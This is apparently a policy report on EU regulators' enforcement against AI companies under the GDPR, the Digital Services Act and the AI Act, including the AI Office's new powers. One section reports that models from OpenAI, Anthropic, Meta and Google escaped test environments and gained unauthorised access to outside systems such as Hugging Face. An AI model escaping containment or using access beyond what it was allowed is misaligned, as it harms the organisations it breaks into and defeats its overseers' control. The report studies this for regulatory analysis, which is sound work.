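OpenAI challenged the fine on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended it on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The judge did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

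The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires a main EU establishment during a case. The judge therefore relied on the Board's Opinion 8/2019, which is not binding in itself. The Board advised that a pending case should move to the new lead authority unless an authority has already adopted a final decision. The Garante adopted its decision more than eight months after Ireland became the lead.

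The Garante replied that the opinion covered only continuing breaches, citing a passage in which the Board wrote that the questions before it "mainly" concerned these. The judge held that "mainly" described the usual case, because a company is more likely to move while a long breach is under way, and did not exclude breaches that had ended.

The judge also gave a practical reason. If competence depended on whether a breach had ended, a court would have to study the merits to find out which authority could study them. Two authorities could also end up handling parts of the same case, as happened to OpenAI.

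Christakis and Monga reject this reasoning in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026). They argue that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. Ireland's power as lead authority comes from OpenAI's establishment there, and the disputed conduct ended before that establishment existed. On their account, it may be impossible to punish breaches from the launch period, and the Court of Justice should perhaps settle the question.

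Their point about finished breaches is strong. The Board's taskforce had written that cases should move to the new lead authority where the infringement was "continuing or continuous", which is closer to the Garante's reading than to the court's. They go a little too far in claiming that Ireland had no connection to the conduct, because people there also used ChatGPT and its data protection authority could have acted for them like any other. It is much less clear that the Irish authority can now fine OpenAI for what happened to people in the other countries.

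The law firm ADVANT Nctm is less concerned, presuming in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the Irish authority will deal with the allegations. But the court could not order Ireland to do so. Regulators outside the EU have got further on the merits. In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

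When the ruling came out, the Garante said it needed to read the reasons before deciding whether to appeal. The page for its decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), now carries a notice that the Garante has "temporarily removed" the text.

The ruling gives a company under investigation in several countries a reason to set up in the EU before the first authority reaches a decision. To stop companies from doing so only on paper, the EU office must actually make the decisions about data and be able to carry them out. In February 2024, two days before Ireland recognised OpenAI's office, the Board adopted an opinion confirming this requirement, which the French authority had applied to Google in 2019. This safeguard depends mostly on the authorities checking that companies meet it.

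### Companies without an EU establishment

National authorities have kept their separate powers over chatbot companies with no establishment in the EU. Replika, made by the American company Luka, is a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. Clothoff, an app run by a company in the British Virgin Islands, generates fake nude images of real people.

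| Service | Authority | Date | Main ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Italy | February 2023 | Risks to children, no valid legal basis | Urgent ban on using Italian users' data |
| Replika | Italy | April 2025 | No valid legal basis, poor information, no age checks | €5 million fine |
| DeepSeek | Italy | January 2025 | Inadequate answers about its use of data | Urgent ban on using Italian users' data |
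| DeepSeek | Netherlands | Early 2025 | Concerns about data sent to China | Investigation and a warning to users |
| DeepSeek | Berlin | June 2025 | Unlawful transfers of data to China | Report to Apple and Google as illegal content |
| Clothoff | Italy | 2025 | Fake nude images of people, including children | Provisional ban on using personal data |

Italy has also fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, €158,000 (Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*). The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary calls the OpenAI fine the only final GDPR enforcement action on the launch period of generative AI. That is true of ChatGPT but not of chatbots in general, because the fine on Luka also concerned Replika's conduct up to February 2023.

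DeepSeek is the clearest case for comparing countries. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked its operators what data they collected and where they kept it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. Two days after its request, the Garante banned them from using Italian users' data, and the ban was still in force in March 2026.

Berlin's authority waited longer and used a different law. In May 2025 it asked DeepSeek to stop sending German users' data to China, meet the GDPR's conditions for doing so, or withdraw its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these. The authority had little hope of collecting a fine in China, so in June it reported the app to Apple and Google under the Digital Services Act's procedure for illegal content. The two American companies then had to decide whether to remove it.

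Italy banned DeepSeek, while the Dutch authority issued a warning and a German authority complained to app stores. About a dozen authorities were investigating DeepSeek in parallel in 2026, according to Christakis and Monga. They warn that under the Rome ruling all those cases could collapse if DeepSeek gained a recognised EU establishment just before the first fine.

Italy's Garante was fairly consistent, banning ChatGPT and DeepSeek at similar speed and for overlapping reasons. The outcomes differed because OpenAI accepted the Garante's conditions, and ChatGPT was back in four weeks, while DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it. But Dutch and Italian users of DeepSeek got different protection because their authorities chose different measures.

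#### What the taskforce is for now

In February 2025, two weeks after Italy's ban on DeepSeek, the Board widened the ChatGPT taskforce to cover AI enforcement in general. It also decided to set up a quick response team for urgent matters.

The taskforce is most useful in cases involving companies without an EU establishment. DeepSeek, for example, has no lead authority, so none of the dozen authorities investigating it has to show the others a draft decision. They can compare evidence and plans through the taskforce, but it can't make them agree, and any of them may still ban a service that the others have only begun to examine.

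### Meta and X train on users' posts

Meta and X both had Irish establishments long before they built AI models, so Ireland's authority led their supervision from the start. In spring 2024 Meta told European users that it would train its models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. noyb then complained to authorities in 11 countries and asked them to use the GDPR's urgency procedure. In June Meta paused the plan throughout the EU after talks with the Irish authority, so none of the 11 authorities had to decide whether to act alone.

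X had already begun using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. In August 2024 the Irish authority applied to the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order to stop it, the first time a lead authority had used this power over AI. X agreed to suspend the practice, and the case ended in September when X made that promise permanent. The promise covered posts that X had used between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and did not settle how X could train on posts after that. In April 2025 the Irish authority opened an inquiry into Grok's training.

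The same office therefore negotiated with Meta and took X to court within two months. The difference was justified because Meta had stopped before training began and X had not. Both outcomes applied across the EU at once, which no authority had managed with ChatGPT.

#### What Opinion 28/2024 settled

During Meta's pause, the Irish authority asked the Board for a common position on when an AI model counts as anonymous, whether legitimate interests can justify building and using one, and what happens if a company trained it unlawfully. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024, three days before the Garante announced its fine on OpenAI.

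| Question | The Board's answer | Left to each authority |
|---|---|---|
| Is a model trained on personal data anonymous? | Only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant | Whether a particular model meets that test |
| Can legitimate interests be the legal basis? | Yes, if the interest is lawful, the data is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh it | How the balance comes out and which safeguards are enough |
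| Does unlawful training make later use unlawful? | Sometimes, but not if the model really is anonymous by the time a company uses it | The remedy, from a fine to erasing the model |

The European Data Protection Board's opinion settled a disagreement about whether AI models are anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, so nobody can ask a company to remove their data from it. In July 2024 Hamburg's authority had argued that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, do not store personal data. Since the Board's opinion, an authority has to examine the particular model and the company's evidence before accepting that claim.

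If an authority does not follow the opinion, another authority or the Commission can take the matter to the Board for a binding decision. But two authorities can both follow the opinion and still reach different results on the same model, because nearly everything depends on case-by-case assessment. PPC Land cites a March 2026 analysis of 19 regulatory guidelines and actions on AI training, which found deep disagreement about the legal basis despite an apparent consensus.

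The Board left out some subjects, including the GDPR's strict rules on sensitive data such as health, religion and political opinions. That was a large gap for Meta's plan because people post about all of these.

#### German objections to Meta's restart

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would start training its AI on 27 May, with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to remove identifying details. The Irish authority let it go ahead but required a report on whether the safeguards worked. The Dutch authority voiced concerns and urged users who did not want to take part to object in time.

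On 23 May the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request to stop Meta. After a preliminary examination, the judges found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, citing the Board's opinion. They had no help from the Board on sensitive data, and decided that the ban on using it did not automatically apply to posts in which users mention other people, unless the person concerned asked Meta to remove the data.

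Hamburg's authority was less convinced than the Irish one and had begun an urgency procedure against Meta. It dropped the procedure after the Cologne ruling because it considered separate action for Germany the wrong way to settle a Europe-wide dispute. In August 2025 another German court, in Schleswig, rejected a similar application from a Dutch foundation because the matter was not urgent enough for summary proceedings.

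Regulators and courts expressed different views, but Meta trained on posts from every member state under the same conditions. The Italian authority had continued its ChatGPT case after the Irish authority became the lead, whereas the Hamburg authority deferred to the Irish one over Meta within days. The result was uniform because the Irish authority's judgement prevailed, and only a preliminary hearing in Cologne had tested that judgement against the objections.

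### Grok's fake images in 2026

In early 2026 the data protection authorities also had to deal with the sexualised images that X users were making with Grok, which were the subject of the Commission's case under the Digital Services Act. Months earlier, the Garante had banned Clothoff from using people's data to make similar images (Garante Privacy, 2026).

In January 2026 the Garante issued a warning that making such images without consent could break the law, but it did not ban Grok. It said it was working with the Irish authority, which is responsible for X. On 17 February the Irish authority opened an inquiry into whether X had complied with the GDPR.

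A milder first step against Grok was defensible because, unlike Clothoff, it does much more than generate fake nudes. The Garante could also have tried the GDPR's urgency procedure. But the simplest explanation for why it banned Clothoff and sent Grok's case to the Irish regulator is that X is established in Ireland.

Before a company has a lead authority, the authority in any of about 30 countries can act, though the Garante has taken most of the formal measures. Once a company has a lead authority, complaints from all those countries depend on that authority's staff and priorities. At a meeting in Dublin in July 2026, the Board warned that the growing use of AI was adding to the number and complexity of complaints, and discussed letting authorities that receive complaints lend resources to the lead authority (PPC Land, 2026). Des Hogan, who chairs the Irish authority, wants more joint operations,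 which authorities have rarely used.

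## Who supervises frontier AI providers under the AI Act, and what have they done so far?

Data protection authorities can act against an AI company only over its use of personal data. The AI Act covers other dangers, such as a model that helps criminals break into a hospital's computers. It gives the European Commission sole responsibility for general-purpose AI models and leaves most AI products to national market surveillance authorities, rather than copying the GDPR's one-stop-shop.

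The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on models since 2 August 2026. By 6 December it had sent formal questions to leading providers and was considering its first cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, but it had not announced any evaluations, orders or fines. The member states started more slowly. In June 2026 only nine of the 27 had designated both of the authorities the act requires.

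### Models and systems

An AI model is the trained network, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models. An AI system is a product built around a model, such as ChatGPT. One model can run inside thousands of systems from different companies.

Under Article 88 of the act, only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model, share certain information with authorities and with companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of systemic-risk models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk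 if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add other models to this group.

Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

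The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes.

A provider's location does not affect who supervises it. The act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A company from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, but the representative's country does not become the lead supervisor. OpenAI's move to Ireland ended Italy's GDPR case against it, but a similar move would not change who supervises a provider under the rules on models.

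### What the 2026 amendment moved to the AI Office

The original AI Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model, but it did not describe this power as exclusive. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the power exclusive when it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR.

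The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and for AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act or qualify as one themselves.

| Example | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A GPT model | AI Office |
| ChatGPT | AI Office, because OpenAI made both the model and the product |
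| Grok inside the social network X | AI Office, because X is a very large platform |
| A recruitment tool that a Danish start-up builds on a GPT model | Danish authority for the tool, AI Office for the model |
| A medical device that a model's developer builds on its own model | National authority |

The medical device stays with national authorities because the legislators made exceptions to the AI Office's supervision of systems that companies build on their own models. National authorities keep systems related to products under EU safety laws, systems for managing critical infrastructure or administering justice, and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office oversees the companies that provide them, but not the other companies that use them. If a Spanish employer uses ChatGPT unlawfully to rank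 job applicants, the employer answers to the Spanish authorities, even though the AI Office supervises OpenAI.

National authorities that suspect a breach in a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act. The Office has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't, twice as long as national coordinators have to answer each other under the Digital Services Act. It must also warn the national authority before banning a system from that country's market.

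#### The same ban, at least 28 enforcers

The amendment also added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The AI Office enforces the ban against Grok on X, while national authorities enforce it against an app such as Clothoff, unless the app's developer also built the general-purpose model behind it. In Italy, the national cybersecurity agency is responsible under the AI Act, not the data protection authority that acted against Clothoff in 2025.

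The Commission can therefore now use both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act against Grok's images. According to the amendment's recitals, it may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. It must also take earlier fines for the same conduct into account, so that the total stays proportionate.

#### Stronger powers over products than over models

The amendment gave the AI Office detailed powers over AI systems, and in several respects these go further than its powers over models.

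| | Models | Systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Main articles | 88 to 94 and 101 | 75 to 75d |
| Entering business premises in the EU | No such power | Yes, with a judge's permission where national law requires it |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for banned practices, 3% or €15 million for most other breaches |
| Daily penalties for disobedience | None in Article 101 | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
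| Who can formally complain | Companies that build on the model | Anyone |

In each pair of fines, the higher amount is the ceiling. So AI Office staff could enter a company's Dublin office to investigate its chatbot, but not to investigate the model behind it. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the Commission can demand very deep access to a model without visiting the company. The difference in complaint rights probably matters more. A member of the public who thinks a model is dangerous has nothing like the GDPR's right to complain, although people who work with a provider can use the AI Office's confidential whistleblower tool.

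### From a request to a fine

If the AI Office suspects that a provider never tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it can start with an informal dialogue, and under Article 91 it can request documents and information by a set date. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted in The Next Web, points out that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

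If a provider's answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state but no veto. The Commission can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate a danger to the whole EU, for example after an alert from its scientific advisers.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how much access a provider must give. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline. It can demand:

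- the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that the network learned in training)
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This stops the company from learning which tests its regulator runs and preparing the next model for them. The Commission gets much more access than it would as a member of the public or a paying subscriber.

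The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It must consider their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months and any shared ownership or staff. The provider can object to an expert who lacks independence or expertise. Finding independent experts could be difficult, because few people know how to evaluate frontier models and many of them have worked with the companies that build them.

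Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk found in the evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding, as it can under the Digital Services Act.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. This power comes from the implementing regulation, and Articles 91 to 93 of the act contain no such power. A company that received such an order might therefore argue that the Commission can't give itself that power in an implementing act.

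#### How a case for a fine runs

Before fining a provider, the Commission must open proceedings and send preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents that the Commission cites, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full, unredacted file, except for internal and official documents, if they promise not to show it to the provider.

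The AI Act's 3% ceiling on these fines is lower than the GDPR's 4% and the Digital Services Act's 6%. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most €600 million. The €15 million alternative is higher than 3% only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Article 101 permits a fine only for an intentional or negligent breach, so the Commission knows from the start that it has to prove intent or negligence. Luxembourg's data protection authority failed to examine either before it fined Amazon.

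The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to finish a case, but the Commission must impose any fine within five years of the breach, or of the end of a continuing breach. Each request for information or similar step restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time a court spends reviewing the Commission's decision does not count.

### The first requests

Before August 2026 the AI Office relied on cooperation. It held what it called "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, remembers its approach as very cooperative. But the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web.

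The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later described the topics as security, outside evaluation of models and monitoring of how people use them. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

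The AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information". Under the amended rules on AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish simple requests from others, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request. A provider that ignored the letter because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

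It is less clear who received the requests, as the Commission published no list. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Zhang (2026), a legal commentator in the Chinese publication *Internet Law Review*, writes that the requests went out much more widely, to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers.

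Zhang's account is hard to reconcile with later events. The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents in August, and according to other reports it sent them formal requests in October. The two companies may therefore have been among those Virkkunen meant. They may have received a general questionnaire in August and specific questions about the incidents later.

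An informal dialogue has no deadline and no fine for a misleading answer, so for at least some weeks, providers with the same duties faced different legal pressure depending on their earlier relationship with the regulator. There is a reasonable case for sparing companies that already cooperate, since it saves work on both sides.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they got in through a previously unknown software flaw. At the end of the month Anthropic reported that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By September Anthropic had raised its count to four incidents.

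Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*, which draws on a Euronews report of 14 October.

By late November the Commission had asked for more information. According to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

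Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could open in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers. Headlines about an EU "investigation" are accurate in the everyday sense, but as of 6 December the Commission had not opened proceedings against either company that could end in a fine.

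The pace so far is not unusually slow. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, about four months after that act began to bind the first very large platforms. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December would come at about the same point.

The choice of companies is harder to judge. Zhang mentions a similar escape by Meta's Muse Spark model, but the reports of planned proceedings name only OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's incident may have been less serious, or Meta may have given better answers. If the Commission opens the two cases, it will need to explain why comparable conduct by another provider led to a different result.

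### Does the act cover a model in testing?

The companies' strongest legal defence is that the escapes happened during tests. The act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

Zhang reads the AI Act's duties on providers as depending on release. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. OpenAI's escaped models were in internal testing and, according to Zhang, OpenAI did not intend to release them. Zhang concludes that the legislators had a finished product in mind and left a gap for dangerous unreleased models. The lawyers Euronews consulted raised the same doubt.

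People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives that view some support, because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would add almost nothing if the duty began only at release.

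Another possible route is weaker. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face is a real-world setting. But the act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an unplanned escape hardly fits that description.

If one of the escaped models was already on sale in Europe, the exemption for work before release would be difficult to apply to it. If none was, the Commission's safest argument would concern the systemic-risk models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in the EU, for which both companies have duties. A test environment that fails to contain an unreleased model is fairly good evidence of how the company evaluates the models it sells, so the Commission could build a case on that failure without claiming any power over unreleased models.

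The gap would remain, though. Zhang compares two American state laws that cover earlier stages of development. California counts the computing power a company uses in retraining, and Illinois names development among the activities it regulates. Zhang notes that even under these laws, the main disclosure duties begin only when a company deploys a model.

### How much capacity does the AI Office have?

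Before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had about 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. If Zhang is right that more than 30 providers received questions, the Office had at most 1.3 safety staff for each of them.

Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was expanding as enforcement began, but the amendment also gave it more to supervise. The AI Office is now exclusively responsible for ChatGPT, Grok and the AI features of the very large platforms, alongside the models. The legislators promised it "adequate resources", but made this subject to the normal budget procedure and didn't specify an amount. They also let it recover its supervision costs from companies whose AI systems break the rules, so it can't recover anything until it finds a violation.

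The Commission has tried to make up for the small staff with outside experts. In June 2026 it appointed 60 experts, mostly academics, to a Scientific Panel for two-year terms, with no more than three from any one country. The panel can vote by simple majority to alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, such an alert lets the Commission request information, evaluate the model and ask for measures, and can lead it to designate a model as posing systemic risk. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on escaped models, how far people can monitor new models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

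The Commission can also appoint panel members as evaluators without a call for applications. This is the quickest way to get expert help, but it will sometimes raise questions under the independence rules. For example, panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for AI developers. His experience qualifies him for the work, but the Commission would still have to consider any recent contracts.

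The AI Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, was still on the Commission's published list of panel members in November. Holding both roles doesn't rule out good advice, but it makes the panel a little less independent of the office it advises.

In November a group of campaign organisations, supported by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, questioned whether the AI Office can check what companies tell it. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results, and to use all its legal powers, up to removing a model from the market. Uuk's newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it is likely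 to give such letters prominence.

The campaigners' concern is reasonable because the 10^25 threshold depends on computing power, and normally only the company knows exactly how much it used. But the Commission can now legally check many of the companies' claims, since it can demand the weights, the code and the same level of access as an employee. It hasn't announced an evaluation yet, so outsiders can't tell whether 40 specialists are enough to carry one out.

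### Most states were late again

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate two kinds of authority. Market surveillance authorities check AI systems on the market and can fine companies. Notifying authorities approve the private bodies that test some high-risk systems before sale. The Future of Life Institute recorded each country's progress as of 17 June 2026.

| Status | Member states |
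|---|---|
| Both designated (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Partly clear (12) | Czechia, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither designated (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Of the 12 states in the middle group, only Spain had designated a market surveillance authority. The other 11 had only a bill, a government memorandum, a report or an announcement. So ten of the 27 states had an authority that could supervise AI systems, and most of the EU's largest economies were not among them. Thirteen states had received formal warnings over their coordinators under the Digital Services Act, while 18 had not finished designating authorities under the AI Act.

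Some states have probably caught up since. Poland's lower house passed its law a few days before the count, and Germany's government had sent a bill to parliament. When enforcement began, the Commission was still reminding states that enforcement depended on national authorities being "properly designated and adequately resourced".

In the amendment, the Parliament and the Council postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, citing the late national authorities and missing technical standards. These rules, which cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement applies in all 27 countries, including the nine that had met their own duties.

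Other rules already apply, including the bans on especially harmful practices, such as manipulative systems, which took effect in February 2025. Since August 2026 chatbots have had to tell users that they are AI, and companies have had to label deepfakes. If a small company breaks one of these rules in a country without an authority, nobody there can use the act's powers against it. The AI Office usually can't step in, because most small companies' systems are outside its responsibility.

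#### Different kinds of authority

The states that did act chose very different bodies. Cyprus gave all the work to its communications regulator. Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies, and Finland also divided it among several. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, and Hungary chose its minister for enterprise development.

Hungary's choice of a minister shows how much discretion the AI Act leaves member states. Authorities must work independently and without bias, but they don't need the complete independence that data protection authorities have, and the act's legislators did not clearly rule out a minister. Under the same articles, a company that sells an AI recruitment tool across the EU could be supervised by a politician in Hungary and a telecoms regulator in Lithuania.

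*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, cites researchers who think this decentralised side dominates the act and could lead to uneven enforcement. The AI Board, where member states meet, can advise and coordinate but, unlike the European Data Protection Board, can't settle disputes. At its meeting on 18 November, members compared their experiences of market surveillance and the banned practices.

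If one country restricts an AI system and another objects, the Commission decides within six months whether the restriction was justified. This procedure can correct an authority that goes too far, but it doesn't help when an authority does nothing or doesn't exist.

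## What does this record predict for the oversight of frontier AI providers?

Only some of the failures of the GDPR and the Digital Services Act carry over to frontier AI. Some came from dividing cases among countries, and the AI Office's exclusive power removes that cause for models, but not for the products that other companies build on them. Slow decisions, long court cases and political pressure mostly had other causes, which remain.

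### No lead country, but a single queue

A provider can't change who supervises its models by moving its EU office, as OpenAI did under the GDPR, and no host country has to pay to supervise it on behalf of other countries' residents.

Companies that sell AI products still have a smaller choice over who supervises them, because the supervisor depends largely on whether the same corporate group made the underlying model. If OpenAI bought a firm whose hiring software runs on a GPT model, its supervision would pass from national authorities to the AI Office, even though the software stayed the same. A company that runs its chatbot on its own model could usually leave the AI Office's supervision by switching to another developer's model. Frontier developers have little reason to do that, since they sell their own models.

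The AI Office could also become a bottleneck. If it is slow, a national authority can't bypass it with an urgent ban on a model, the way Norway's authority bypassed Ireland's over Meta's advertising. The national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers, but the AI Act sets no deadline for an answer.

Enforcement of the Digital Services Act gives some idea of how long it might take to fine an AI provider. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) reports that the AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission department that also enforces the platform rules. The Commission imposed its three fines on platforms 19 to 28 months after opening each case. If it opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and worked at the same pace, it would impose a fine between August 2028 and May 2029.

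If a decision took two years, OpenAI would probably have replaced the models in question by then. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), points out that providers can say they have shut down a model and now use a different one. A fine at that stage can still deter the next breach, but a recall would come too late to matter. Binding commitments could be quicker, as in the TikTok Lite case, which took the Commission three and a half months.

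### Who would notice a breach?

Data protection authorities learn of many breaches from complaints, because a person who asked for a copy of their data and didn't get it knows that something went wrong. Hardly anyone outside a frontier developer can tell whether it skipped a test for biological risks. The AI Office therefore depends on what providers report, what its own staff find and what insiders disclose.

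Incident reporting has already failed at least once. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the AI Act requires. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

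The AI Office has few staff to do its own checking. Its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 just before enforcement began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned in May that the planned resources did not match "the scale and complexity" of the work.

The AI Office's small staff could matter more than a shortage did at any one data protection authority. When the Dutch authority took almost no corrective measures, German authorities took thousands, and people in Germany were no worse off. If the AI Office misses a dangerous model, no other authority is checking compliance with the same duties. Centralising enforcement removes the differences between countries, but it also means that one office's mistakes affect all 27 member states.

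### Similar incidents, different providers

Enforcement outcomes depended heavily on the country under the GDPR, but for frontier models they could depend on the provider. The comparison of TikTok's and X's advertising archives already suggested this for platforms.

The escaped models are an early test of this oversight. The reports of planned proceedings leave out Google as well as Meta, though both had similar incidents. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Its disclosure came later than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so the Commission may not have caught up.

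The AI Office sent its first requests to more than 30 providers, according to an Agence Europe report that Soares links to. That makes Zhang's account of a wide mailing more likely. The Office's next steps will be better evidence of whether it treats providers equally, because sending a questionnaire takes a regulator much less work than bringing a case.

### Courts and political pressure

Companies fought GDPR decisions for years, and frontier providers have the money to do the same. But central enforcement improves the appeal process. Challenges to Commission decisions go to the General Court and then, on appeal, to the Court of Justice, so no national court can impose its own rules on the case. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, a challenge does not suspend the decision unless the court orders it, whereas Amazon's appeals in Luxembourg's national courts suspended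 its GDPR fine for more than four years. The EU courts can also raise or lower an AI Act fine themselves, so an error in the amount need not restart the case.

None of that makes the judges faster. A year after the Commission fined X, the General Court had not ruled on the challenge.

Providers will probably first dispute whether the act covers models still in testing. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties for an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no clear consensus on the question. National authorities might have answered it in 27 different ways. The Commission's single answer is more uniform, but if judges disagree with it, the same mistake will have been made in every member state.

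The public record also doesn't show which versions of the models are available in the EU. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say, although a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that it could recall a model in extreme cases. A company can't withdraw a model from the EU market if it never released that model there.

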